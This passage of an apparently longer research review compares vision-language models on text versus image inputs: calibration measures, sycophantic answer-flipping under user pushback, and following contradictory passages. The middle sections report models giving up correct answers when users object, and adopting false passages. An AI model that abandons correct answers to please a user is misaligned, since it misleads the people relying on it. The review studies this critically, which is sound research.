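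The same reasoning applies to o3, which got 98.3% of the typed graph problems right but had an ECE of 0.085. Overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the share of wrong answers, here 0.017, so most of that error must be underconfidence. o3's average confidence on these problems was therefore between about 90% and 93%. With pictures, its accuracy fell to 84.5% and its ECE to 0.034, which puts its average confidence between about 81% and 88%. o3 did become less confident, but part of the improvement in ECE came from its accuracy falling towards its confidence on the typed problems, which had been too low.

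### Harder typed questions have the same effect

The other comparison by Xuan and colleagues, on MMMU-Pro, is closer to rendered text, because only the question moves from typed text into the picture. They also ran the typed questions with four options instead of ten, which makes them easier without any change of modality. Averaged over all 14 models, the results are:

| Condition | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
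|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question, 4 options | 64.3% | 0.262 | 90.5% | 0.649 |
| Typed question, 10 options | 53.7% | 0.362 | 89.9% | 0.659 |
| Question in the picture, 10 options | 47.5% | 0.421 | 89.5% | 0.660 |

(AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

Going from four options to ten lowered the models' accuracy by 10.6 points and raised their ECE by 10.0. Moving the question into the picture lowered accuracy by about 6.2 points and raised ECE by 5.9. On average, ECE rose by about 0.94 points for every point of accuracy lost in both cases, whereas it should have risen faster in the second if pictures weakened the models' habit of matching confidence to accuracy.

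Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct is one exception. Its accuracy fell by 6.2 points and its ECE rose by 8.9 points, so its confidence probably rose slightly as it did worse. But it also became slightly more confident when answer options were added to the typed questions, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers a little better with pictures.

The prompts differ too. When the question is in a picture, the prompt includes an instruction to transcribe it before solving it. This puts the question into the model's own text, which might bring back a habit that depends on typed language. The result therefore applies only to transcribed questions, and a model that answers directly from the picture could behave differently. There also seem to be no comparable figures for the leading models of late 2026.

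Language models show the same pattern on text-only questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that they were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a "hard-easy effect" long familiar from research on people. To vary difficulty while keeping everything else the same, they asked models to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Life tables give the true chance. With a margin of one year, the models averaged 34.2% confidence when the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they averaged 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

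### Measuring the response to difficulty

A more informative measure than ECE is how far confidence falls when accuracy falls on the same items. With subscripts for text mode and image mode, this is

$$R = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{conf}}_T - \overline{\mathrm{conf}}_I}{\mathrm{acc}_T - \mathrm{acc}_I}$$

*R* is 0 if a model always states the same confidence, and 1 if its confidence falls as far as its accuracy. Researchers can also calculate this ratio for any other change in difficulty, such as a harder typed question, and compare it with the ratio for a picture.

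Both versions of each question are pictures in Ferdous (2026), *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*. Qwen2-VL-2B had to name the dish in each of 100 food photographs, choosing from four options. Ferdous then blurred, tilted, compressed or darkened the photographs. In the darkest versions, accuracy dropped from 99% to 22%, about chance, while average stated confidence dropped by only 2.9 points.

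| What became harder | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in confidence (points) | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish in a darkened photograph (Qwen2-VL-2B) | 77.0 | 2.9 | 0.04 |
| Function as a picture (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | 38.8 | 3 to 4, inferred | about 0.1 |
| MMMU-Pro question moved into the picture (14 models) | 6.2 | 0.4, inferred | 0.06 |
| MMMU-Pro question with six more typed options (14 models) | 10.6 | 0.6, inferred | 0.06 |
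| Typed lifespan guess with a narrower margin (11 models) | 82.4 | 46.3 | 0.56 |

Confidence responds strongly to difficulty only in the lifespan test. There, the prompt states the margin of error, so the model can judge how hard the question is, whereas a blurred or darkened picture doesn't show how much the model has missed. Michael and colleagues' regressions imply that confidence fell by about 83 points for every 100 points of added difficulty in reasoning models, but by only about 27 in ordinary chat models. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed.

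So a low *R* with pictures doesn't by itself show that a disposition is tied to text. To show that, the model's confidence would have to respond well when typed questions get harder and poorly when pictures do. Most of the models on MMMU-Pro respond poorly even with typed questions, so they are poor subjects for this test. o3 is a better subject because its confidence was the most informative. Its AUROC on MMMU-Pro was 0.800 with typed questions and 0.803 with questions in the picture, which suggests that its confidence stayed about as informative when the words moved into the picture.

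### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, gives an example of why it can matter more than ECE. Model A gives 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and gives 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong.

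| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 80% | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16 | 1.0 |

Model A has the better ECE, but only Model B's confidence tells a user which answers to check.

On IsoBench, unlike on MMMU-Pro, AUROC falls sharply with pictures, from 0.773 to 0.569 overall for GPT-4.1 and from 0.933 to 0.751 for o3. Part of this drop comes from pooling the subjects rather than from worse calibration. With text, nearly all of o3's mistakes are in chess, so it can score well by being less confident about chess. With pictures, it makes many more mistakes in the other subjects, so lower confidence about chess helps less. For both models, the overall text AUROC is higher than the text AUROC in any single subject.

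The comparison is somewhat fairer on chess alone, because the models make many mistakes in both forms. Even so, 11 of the 14 models had a lower AUROC with pictures. InternVL3-78B fell from 0.771 to 0.535, which is almost chance, while o3 fell only from 0.857 to 0.802. This is the best sign in these results that pictures can make confidence less reliable as well as reduce accuracy. It isn't conclusive, because the chess items mix two tasks of very different difficulty and the typed version gives more information about the moves.

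AUROC also depends somewhat on difficulty. According to *The future of metacognition research*, it is unaffected by a general tendency to state high or low confidence, but it still changes with task performance. On an easy task, most right answers rest on strong evidence and most wrong ones on weak evidence, so they are easy to tell apart, but on a hard task both rest on weak evidence, which makes them harder to distinguish. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of metacognition on human data and found that many depended strongly on task performance and none was ideal.

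Some of the alternatives correct for performance, but most need a task with exactly two choices. Cacioli uses a measure without that restriction:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and the numerator is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. A score of 0 means that confidence is uninformative. In four small language models answering typed trivia questions, the score ranged from 0.151 to 0.300, and the most accurate model, Gemma 2, had the lowest. (Cacioli measured confidence from the probabilities of the words in the answer, not by asking the model.)

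Cacioli's original scoring program missed correct answers inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The first results showed a perfect inverse relation between a model's accuracy and how informative its confidence was. After the program was corrected, this relation weakened on one question set and vanished on the other. Models often give shorter answers to image questions than to text questions, so a scoring program with this flaw could by itself create a calibration gap between the image and text versions.

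Ranking measures such as AUROC are unreliable when a model makes few mistakes. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got only about eight typed mathematics questions wrong, so its AUROC of 0.495 on the typed set means very little. Ferdous's headline comparison has the same weakness. On clean photographs, the model's word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.92 and its stated confidence 0.49, but the model was 99% accurate on 100 photographs, so both figures depend on a single mistake. The comparison under strong glare is more convincing because it includes 13 mistakes (0.91 for word probabilities against 0.69 for stated confidence). In the darkest photographs, with 78 mistakes, neither measure separates right answers from wrong ones well (0.62 against 0.68).

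### ECE among equally hard items

Researchers can still use ECE if they compare items of equal difficulty. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy items and 50% of hard ones. In both modes, it states 90% confidence on the easy items and 80% on the hard ones. Of 100 questions, 60 are easy for it as text but only 20 are easy as pictures.

| | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 60 | 20 |
| Hard items | 40 | 80 |
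| ECE among easy items | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ECE among hard items | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Overall ECE | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The overall ECE rises by two thirds, but nothing changes within each group. If the model instead stated 90% confidence on the hard pictures too, ECE among hard items would be 0.30 with text and 0.40 with pictures. That difference would be evidence of a weaker disposition in image mode.

The groups have to reflect how hard each item is for this model in this mode, which a researcher can estimate by asking it the same question many times. Xuan and colleagues report only totals, so nobody can form these groups from their tables.

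### Does the model use what it saw?

Confidence may respond so little to bad pictures partly because the model doesn't use its own description of the picture. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-4B describe an image, reason and answer, and then state its confidence. When they replaced the description with a substantially different one, the confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases. When the model wrote words of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence changed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 in 78.5% of cases.

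They also hid some or all of the model's written reasoning from it before it stated its confidence. Hiding up to three quarters of the reasoning lowered confidence slightly, but hiding all of it raised confidence again. The model could still see the image and the question, so it may have judged the difficulty from those.

Training can lower ECE without fixing this. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to give one score for what it saw and another for its reasoning, and combines them with a harmonic mean. A model that gives 0.4 for seeing and 0.9 for reasoning gets

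$$\frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 + 0.9} \approx 0.55$$

so one weak step pulls down the total. This seems well suited to hard pictures. But Yang and colleagues found that after such training, confidence barely moved in 82% to 90% of cases when they swapped the description. That comparison is a little unfair to the method, because they averaged the changes in the two scores, and a new description need not affect the score for reasoning. Still, a low ECE is clearly not enough to show that a model's confidence depends on what it saw.

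Xuan and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, asking the model to describe the picture and rate that description before answering. On IsoBench's pictures, this lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's ECE from 0.431 to 0.365, with about half of the improvement coming from a 3.3-point rise in accuracy. Asking the model to reconsider its solution lowered ECE less, to 0.402. By the same rough calculation, though, it lowered confidence slightly more, from about 97% to 92.5%, compared with 93.5% for the description step. The description step may therefore help mostly by making the answers more accurate.

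### When a description replaces the picture

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, found that calibration got much worse when they replaced pictures with text, which appears to be the opposite of what Xuan and colleagues found. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, 4,500 questions about photographs, then replaced each photograph with a written description, and finally with a new picture that an image generator made from the description.

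| Input | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 88.3% | 0.088 | 97.1% |
| Description | 72.3% | 0.254 | 97.7% |
| Picture generated from the description | 84.4% | 0.149 | 99.3% |

Kim and colleagues rightly call the result for descriptions severe overconfidence. But accuracy fell by 16.0 points and ECE rose by 16.6, so a nearly constant confidence of about 97% would produce almost the same numbers.

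The descriptions are also a poor match for the photographs. LLaVA wrote them itself, in at most 200 tokens and without seeing the question, and they can contain its mistakes. One describes a market with "at least nine people" and "multiple apples", which is little help in working out how many apples there are. The text version therefore often lacks the answer, and the pair belongs to the loosest grade of matching.

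The results with generated pictures suggest that lost information is not the whole explanation. The generator had no access to the photograph, yet its pictures recovered 12 of the 16 lost points of accuracy. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model needs visual input to work properly. That is plausible for a model trained to answer questions about images, although the generator may also have added ordinary details that happened to be right. Accuracy was 4 points lower with generated pictures than with photographs, and ECE was 6 points higher, so the generated pictures restored accuracy better than calibration.

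Their other comparison is harder to explain by accuracy alone. They gave typed multiple-choice questions to LLaVA and to Vicuna, the language model LLaVA was built on. Vicuna was right 53.9% of the time with an ECE of 0.201, while LLaVA was right 39.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.420. ECE rose by 22 points, more than the 14-point fall in accuracy, which suggests that LLaVA was also more confident than Vicuna. If that is right, training on images can damage calibration on text, so text mode is not a safe baseline for calibration.

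However, the size of this effect depends on the measure. These figures use the probability the model gives to its chosen option, not its stated confidence. With semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, ECE rose by only 5 points while accuracy fell by 13. The team found a smaller difference in the same direction between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct (0.034 and 0.078), but that language model had no instruction training, so post-training could explain the difference as easily as images could.

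Much of LLaVA's overconfidence was also easy to remove. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number, cut LLaVA's ECE on the typed questions from 0.420 to 0.095 without changing any answers. Kim and colleagues fitted that number on similar questions. Ferdous fitted one on clean photographs and applied it to damaged ones, where it lowered ECE in most conditions but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in the darkest condition. A correction fitted on typed questions could likewise raise ECE on pictures that are much harder for the model.

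## Pushback: do models give in more easily when the question is an image?

Vision-language models change their answers under pushback more often when they see a picture than when they read a description, but nobody has yet shown that they are more deferential about pictures when the text and image versions are equally hard. Pi and colleagues, who named the "sycophantic modality gap" in September 2025, compared pictures with descriptions that stated the answer, so their text task was much easier. There seems to be no published test of pushback that presents the same words both as typed text and as an image.

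### Pictures against descriptions

Pi and colleagues used yes-or-no questions from MME, a general test of vision-language models. To compare images with text, they took the questions about the presence, number, position and colour of objects and replaced each picture with a written description. If the question was whether a boy's shirt is blue, the description mentioned a boy in a blue shirt.

Each model first answered with no opinion from the user, and then under six other conditions:

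- In four of them, the user adds a hesitant opinion to the question, which favours the right answer, doubts the right answer, favours the wrong answer or doubts the wrong answer.
- In the other two, the conversation already contains an answer (right in one, wrong in the other), and the user replies "I don't think that's right. Please answer again."

The flip rate here is the share of answers under the six conditions that differ from the model's answer when the user gives no opinion. The table also gives the score, out of 800, after the user objects to a right answer, the condition closest to the Australia example.

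| Model | Flip rate, picture | Flip rate, description | Score after objection, picture | Score after objection, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 19.44% | 13.54% | 313 | 128 |
| InternVL2-76B | 13.06% | 0.14% | 477 | 795 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 15.56% | 5.00% | 595 | 785 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.68% | 2.08% | 710 | 775 |
| GPT-4o | 12.36% | 7.5% | 513 | 750 |

All five models changed more answers on the image versions than on the text versions. The percentages are consistent with a total of 1,440 answers (240 questions under six conditions), so InternVL2-76B's 0.14% would be two changed answers.

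InternVL2-8B is an exception to the pattern in one condition. When the user plainly objected to a right answer, it did much worse with descriptions than with pictures. Its description scores in the other five conditions were all between 765 and 795, so nearly all of its changed answers on text came from this one. Its average flip rate does not show this difference, although plain objection is the condition that most resembles ordinary pushback.

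### A text version that contains the answer

The descriptions make the text task very easy, as if the typed question about Australia came with a note saying that the capital is Canberra. Before any user opinion was given, InternVL2-76B scored 795 out of 800 on descriptions but 683 on pictures. When the description contains the answer, the model strongly favours it over the alternative, so a hesitant opinion is unlikely to change its response. The pair belongs to the loosest grade of matching, and the difficulty account predicts a gap like this even if the model is no more deferential when the question is an image.

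Some of the flips on pictures were corrections. InternVL2-76B's picture score rose from 683 to 750 when the user favoured the right answer, and every answer that the user's hint corrected counted as a flip. On descriptions, the model had almost no wrong answers to correct. In the two conditions where the conversation already contained an answer, the researchers appear to have supplied that answer. A model that was wrong at first and then stood by the supplied right answer would therefore be counted as flipping.

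Huang and Zhang found that pressure shifts models towards "no" on yes-or-no questions. A model with this bias will change some answers when challenged, even if it isn't deferring to the user.

GPT-4o provides better evidence of a real gap because its starting scores were almost equal, at 677 on pictures and 690 on descriptions. After an objection to a right answer, it scored 513 on pictures and 750 on descriptions. But similar starting scores don't prove that its confidence was the same on both. The open models scored 780 or more on the same kind of description, so something other than difficulty, perhaps the format of its replies, may have lowered GPT-4o's score on descriptions.

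Some of GPT-4o's flips also went against the user. With pictures, its score fell from 677 to 632 when the user favoured the right answer and rose to 714 when the user favoured the wrong one. *PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of about 2,000 questions on images, defines a similar pattern as a "reactance paradox", in which a model goes wrong after a correct hint but stays right after a misleading one. Flips against the user raise the flip rate but aren't deference, whatever caused them in GPT-4o.

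### Blurring the picture

To support their staged-training explanation, Pi and colleagues lowered the pictures' resolution, this time using 11 sets of MME questions. At a sixteenth of the original resolution, the flip rate rose from 19.5% to 22.2% for InternVL2-8B, from 18.6% to 22.3% for LLaVA-NeXT-8B and from 11.1% to 12.5% for InternVL2-76B. For two Qwen models, tested only down to a quarter of the resolution, it rose by 1.3 and 0.1 percentage points.

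Less legible pictures therefore lead to slightly more changed answers, which the difficulty account explains just as well. InternVL2-76B scored the same at full and one-sixteenth resolution when no opinion was given. The blur may have reduced the top answer's lead over the alternatives on many questions without changing which answer was ahead, so researchers who match only on accuracy could miss a difference in difficulty.

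The increases are small compared with the gaps between pictures and descriptions, which were 13 points for InternVL2-76B and 11 for LLaVA-NeXT-8B. This is still consistent with the difficulty account, because a red bus is often recognisable even when blurred, whereas a description removes the need to recognise it at all.

Typed questions provide further evidence that a less confident model gives in more easily. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* measured open models' uncertainty by asking them each question 100 times, then suggested a new wrong option. When a model's answers to a question had varied at all, it switched 11 to 28 percentage points more often, depending on the subject. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when it was certain and 77% when it wasn't.

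Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged models' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which is very close to the objection in the Australia example. In three small models, the probability of the first answer predicted which correct answers the model would keep, with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.80. Confidence was only part of the explanation, since Qwen3-4B still abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

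None of these studies measured confidence on both versions of a question and then applied the same objection, so it is unknown how much of the picture effect is due to lower confidence.

### Teaching a model to stand firm

To make models give in less easily, Pi and colleagues trained them on conversations about pictures in which the user is wrong and the model keeps to the truth. The models also stopped accepting corrections even when the user was right, apparently because they had learned to repeat their first answer instead of judging what the user said.

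The team then proposed Sycophantic Reflective Tuning, which trains a model on 30,000 examples to write a description of the picture, work out whether the user's comment is misleading or corrective, and only then answer. The first two columns of figures below are the published rates for Qwen2-VL-7B. The last two apply those rates to a hypothetical model that starts with 85 right answers out of 100, and show how many are right after the user objects.

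| Version of Qwen2-VL-7B | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | User disputes every answer | User disputes only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.0% | 34.4% | 79.1 | 90.2 |
| Trained to resist | 0.6% | 6.2% | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| Reflective tuning | 3.5% | 28.9% | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| Tuning without the reflection step | 1.6% | 10.2% | 85.2 | 86.5 |
| Prompted to reflect, no training | 35.1% | 60.0% | 64.2 | 94.0 |

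The model that changes its answers least often would rank first in a test that used only misleading objections. But it is the least useful of the five for a user who objects only when the model is wrong, and the model that changes its answers most often is the best. To tell whether a model distinguishes good objections from bad ones, researchers need to measure both how often it corrects wrong answers and how often it gives up right ones. Reflective tuning seems to help with this, at least on these questions. It keeps most of the original model's correction rate while cutting the right answers it gives up by almost three quarters. It did less well with LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the correction rate fell from 41.7% to 25.2%. It is also slower, taking almost eight minutes for 1,200 questions instead of about two.

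Pi and colleagues suggest that the method works by restoring the model's confidence in pictures. That explanation is incomplete, because a model trained to describe the picture and answer, without reflection, changed its answers almost as rarely as the one trained to resist. Pi and colleagues also didn't test the tuned models on text descriptions, so it is unclear whether the gap between text and pictures closed.

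Net accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates. Lee gives the change in accuracy when a user challenges every answer as

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

where *a* is the accuracy before the challenge, *c* the share of wrong answers corrected and *k* the share of right answers given up. With the original Qwen2-VL-7B's rates, a model that got 85% of typed questions right would lose 5.9 points. If it got 65% of the pictures right and behaved identically, it would gain 3.6 points. Pushback would appear to harm the model in text mode and help it in image mode, although it treated the user in exactly the same way.

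An earlier benchmark had already shown the trade-off between resisting pushback and accepting corrections. *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduced MM-SY, a set of 1,500 simple questions about photographs. After the model answers, the user asks it to choose a particular wrong option. LLaVA-1.5 gave in about 95% of the time, and GPT-4V between 31% and 57%, depending on the user's tone. Training LLaVA-1.5 to prefer firm replies reduced its rate to 5%, but the share of corrections it accepted fell from 99% to 2%, even though the training included examples of accepting a correction.

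This side effect may be avoidable. In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) studied models that take speech and sound. They fine-tuned one on 5,000 examples, with three misleading examples for every corrective one, and it became harder to mislead and easier to correct. The three teams used different models and methods, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

### How a model abandons what it saw

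A model can give in by misreporting the picture or by simply accepting the user's word. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (August 2026) tried to separate these by examining the reasoning that five models wrote before answering. They used clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs that test for stereotypes. They kept only questions that a model first got right, then had the user assert a wrong answer. When the user did so in a second turn, the rate at which models adopted the wrong answer ranged from 11% (Grok 4.2) to 54% (Mistral Small 4).

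When models gave in on clock questions, they usually began by changing their description of the picture. On stereotype questions they more often began by deferring to the user, and on pathology images they did a mixture of the two. Islam and colleagues call this part exploratory because the people and models who labelled the reasoning agreed less about where the change began than about whether it had happened.

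They also tested whether the altered reasoning causes the wrong answer. They took cases in which a model had given in to all five forms of pressure, restored its earlier, correct reasoning, and asked only for a final answer, with the picture and the user's claim still in place. The model returned to the right answer in 79.2% of mathematics cases but only 31.4% of pathology cases. The mathematics result suggests that the answer largely depends on the written reasoning, although a completed solution may already state the answer, leaving the model only to copy it.

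Islam and colleagues think that models yield more on pathology images and clocks because they can gradually talk themselves out of a fine visual judgment. Uncertainty could also explain this pattern. The pathology questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guesses will be "right at first" half the time, and there was only one clock question that all five models could answer without pressure. Neither this study nor MM-SY has strictly matched text versions of its questions, so they show how models yield on images but not whether they yield more than on text.

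The timing of the misleading claim also matters. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, paired 499 strange pictures with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect to see. The sentence was accompanying text, not a user's objection. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% when it received the picture and sentence together. When one query described the picture and a second reconciled that description with the sentence, it scored 84.2% if the first query left out the sentence and 63.7% if it included it. So for this model, reading the false claim early seems to have changed what it reported seeing. Kimi-K2.5, however, did slightly better when the first query included the sentence.

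Four of the six conditions in Pi and colleagues' test include the user's opinion with the question. These conditions may therefore measure how an opinion affects the way the model processes the image, as well as how likely it is to keep an answer it has already reached.

Attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, provide some evidence about the mechanism. Pi and colleagues found that after the user gave an opinion, attention to a picture fell to 59% of its previous level in layer 10, compared with 66% for text. Any added words take attention from what came before, so only the extra fall for pictures is informative, and it is small. Li, Ji and colleagues increased attention to the picture in a model's later layers. This reduced yielding without any training, which is better evidence that weak attention to the picture contributes to it. They didn't try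 this with typed passages, which may also receive too little attention.

### Typing or picturing the objection

The user's objection was typed in all the picture studies above, but it can also change form. In the Australia example, the user can type the question or send a screenshot of it, and can then type "I don't think that's right" or send a screenshot of those words. This gives four combinations. Let *Y* be the share of right answers the model gives up, with the first subscript for the form of the question and the second for the form of the objection (T for typed, I for image). The interaction measures whether picturing the objection has a larger effect when the question is also a picture:

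$$\text{interaction} = (Y_{II} - Y_{IT}) - (Y_{TI} - Y_{TT})$$

If the difficulty account is right, models should give in more often when the question is an image, but a clearly legible image of the objection should change little. The text-bound account leads to a less definite prediction. Researchers often trace deference to training on human feedback, and if that training used mostly typed conversations, deference could be as closely tied to text as firmness is. In that case, a screenshot of the question might make the model less firm, while a screenshot of the objection might make it less deferential, an effect that a study would miss if it showed only the question as an image.

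Nobody appears to have published this experiment with rendered text. The nearest equivalent is in speech. Yao and colleagues gave three model families arithmetic and moral questions in all four combinations of typing and speech, and averaged the results over six kinds of user influence:

| Question | User's comment | Right answers changed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | Typed | 14.1% | 30.6% |
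| Typed | Spoken | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Spoken | Typed | 18.5% | 19.1% |
| Spoken | Spoken | 41.5% | 22.7% |

Speaking either part alone added about 4 points to the share of right answers that changed. Speaking both added 27 points, which is 18.6 more than the two separate increases combined (the interaction). The increase from the third row to the fourth is hard to attribute to a harder question, because the question is spoken in both rows.

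It could still be an artefact. The spoken comment seems to have included the first exchange, so the model may have received its own earlier answer as audio instead of text. Judging by the published percentages, the fully spoken condition also appears to have used only about 100 questions from each set, far fewer than the condition with spoken questions and typed comments.

Models may not respond to pictures as they do to speech. In an experiment reported in *Render Before Reading* (2026), six models received two conflicting instructions, one typed and one in a picture. Given one instruction at a time, the models followed nearly all of them, whether typed or pictured. When the two conflicted, all six favoured the typed instruction, by factors from 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 for Kimi-K2.6. Models might therefore give less weight to an objection in a picture than to a typed one, and a model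 could look firmer in image mode only because it attended less to the user. But an objection doesn't compete with another instruction in the same way, so the effect could be much smaller.

Researchers who run the experiment with screenshots should keep the model's first answer as typed text in all four conditions. They should also include the usual controls for difficulty and for answers that change without an objection.

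The text and image versions should also allow replies of the same length. Pi and colleagues asked for a single word or phrase, but Lee found that short replies hide self-correction. With at most 96 tokens to answer an objection, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and gave up 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and gave up 14%. OLMo-2 7B never changed an answer when it had to reply at once, but gave up 20% of its right answers when it could write freely. Sun and colleagues found that models often write less when the question is an image, so a difference in reply length alone could make a model look less likely to give in, or less able to correct itself, on image questions.

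## Truthfulness: do models trust the same passage differently as text and as an image?

Vision-language models don't always give a passage the same weight as an image as they do when it is typed. In the published study closest to a strict test, nine of 13 models followed a passage that contradicted their beliefs more often when it was rendered as an image than when it was typed, and four followed it less often. That split held on both datasets. Most of the differences are small, but a few are large in each direction. They count as failures of truthfulness only when the passage is false.

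Researchers use "truthfulness" for at least three abilities:

- **Recalling a fact.** With nothing but its training to go on, the model answers that Australia's capital is Canberra.
- **Resisting a common falsehood.** The model doesn't answer "Sydney", although many people would.
- **Resisting a false passage.** The model keeps to Canberra when a document in front of it states that the capital is Sydney.

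A model can have one of these without the others. For example, a model that ignored every document would resist all false passages but might still repeat popular errors. Resisting a false passage is similar to keeping an answer when a user pushes back, except that the pressure comes from a document.

Some benchmarks use words like "true" and "honest" to describe how a model handles the picture itself. *When Slower Isn't Truer* (2025) examines whether a model's statements match what a picture shows. In *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025) count a model as honest if it admits that a question can't be answered from the picture. The 28 models they tested did so only 21.3% of the time on average. These tests have no obvious text version.

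### One passage in two forms

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, from September 2026, is the study closest to the strict design. It gives the model a typed question and a passage that contradicts the model's prior belief. The passage is either typed or shown as an image of the same words in black DejaVu Sans on white. The passages come from the datasets ConflictQA, which has passages written by GPT-4 about little-known people and things, and NQ-SWAP, which has real reference passages with the answer replaced by another name.

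To establish each model's beliefs, the researchers first asked it every question five times as multiple choice, without a passage, and kept only the questions where all five answers agreed. If the model chose "none of the above", they treated its own short answer as its belief. They kept 1,198 of ConflictQA's 9,544 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4,049 for GPT-4o. Because each model has its own set of questions, comparing one model's text and image results is safer than comparing models.

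The model then answers three times with the passage in front of it. The following rate *F* is the share of questions on which all three answers match the passage. The normalised gap divides the difference between the modes by their sum:

$$G_{\text{norm}} = \frac{F_I - F_T}{F_I + F_T} \times 100$$

On ConflictQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 53.3% of the pictured passages and 21.3% of the typed ones, so its normalised gap (the difference divided by the sum) is 32.0 / 74.6, or about 42.9%. The rates in the table below are calculated from the normalised gaps and the percentage-point differences, which the study reports separately.

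| Model | Dataset | Typed | Picture | Difference (points) | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ConflictQA | 21% | 53% | +32.0 | +42.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | NQ-SWAP | 34% | 55% | +20.1 | +22.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | ConflictQA | 30% | 41% | +10.8 | +15.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | NQ-SWAP | 32% | 34% | +2.5 | +3.80 |
| GPT-4o | ConflictQA | 54% | 65% | +11.6 | +9.75 |
| GPT-4o | NQ-SWAP | 29% | 22% | −7.6 | −14.74 |
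| InternVL3-38B | ConflictQA | 88% | 88% | +0.8 | +0.46 |
| InternVL3-38B | NQ-SWAP | 60% | 71% | +11.2 | +8.53 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | ConflictQA | 93% | 77% | −15.5 | −9.17 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | NQ-SWAP | 57% | 28% | −29.2 | −34.17 |

Normalising makes a difference look larger when both rates are low. Rates of 3% and 1% give a normalised gap of 50, while 93% and 91% give about 1, although both pairs are two points apart. GPT-4o's normalised gap is therefore larger on NQ-SWAP, even though its difference in points is larger on ConflictQA.

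The study describes the overall result as a weak but pervasive preference for images. The average difference across all 13 models is 3.4 points on ConflictQA and 2.1 on NQ-SWAP. Without Claude Sonnet 4.5, the averages fall to 1.0 and 0.6. So there is little sign of a general preference, and much clearer evidence that individual models differ.

The rate of following the passage is also strict, because a question counts only if all three answers follow it. If Claude's three answers were independent, rates of 53% and 21% would correspond to following the passage in about 81% and 60% of single answers. The measure therefore understates how often a model with inconsistent answers follows the passage. When a question doesn't count, the model may still have departed from its original belief, either by giving mixed answers or by giving one that matches neither the belief nor the passage.

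### Can misreading explain it?

A model that misreads a name in an image can't repeat that name, so poor legibility should make models follow passages less when they are shown as images. Reading difficulty could therefore explain the LLaVA models' results but not Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

One experiment supports the difficulty account for LLaVA. When the researchers cut Qwen2.5-VL's pictures into small square views, as LLaVA does, Qwen's normalised gap on NQ-SWAP went from +9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9, with no change to the model. Resizing LLaVA's pictures in Qwen's style had little effect (−34.9 to −30.9). Picture handling can therefore produce a preference for text, but it isn't the whole cause in LLaVA.

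The study's reading check doesn't rule out misreading as an explanation. LLaVA-v1.6-7B and two other open models transcribed the passages almost perfectly, but the score, ROUGE-L, measures how much of the wording matches over the whole passage. In NQ-SWAP the replaced name matters most, and misreading it would barely lower the score. The check also leaves out Claude and the GPT models, though misreading couldn't explain why they followed images more than text.

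The text-bound account is a plausible explanation for Claude's results. If Claude learned to doubt implausible documents mostly from typed examples, it might doubt pictured ones less reliably. The artefact account is also possible, because a model may treat an attached picture as something the user specifically wants it to rely on. Testing a typed passage with a blank picture attached would help separate the two accounts, but the study did not include this condition. In its tests of other models, colouring the whole text or background changed the results little, while highlighting only the answer changed them a lot.

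### When following the passage is the truthful thing to do

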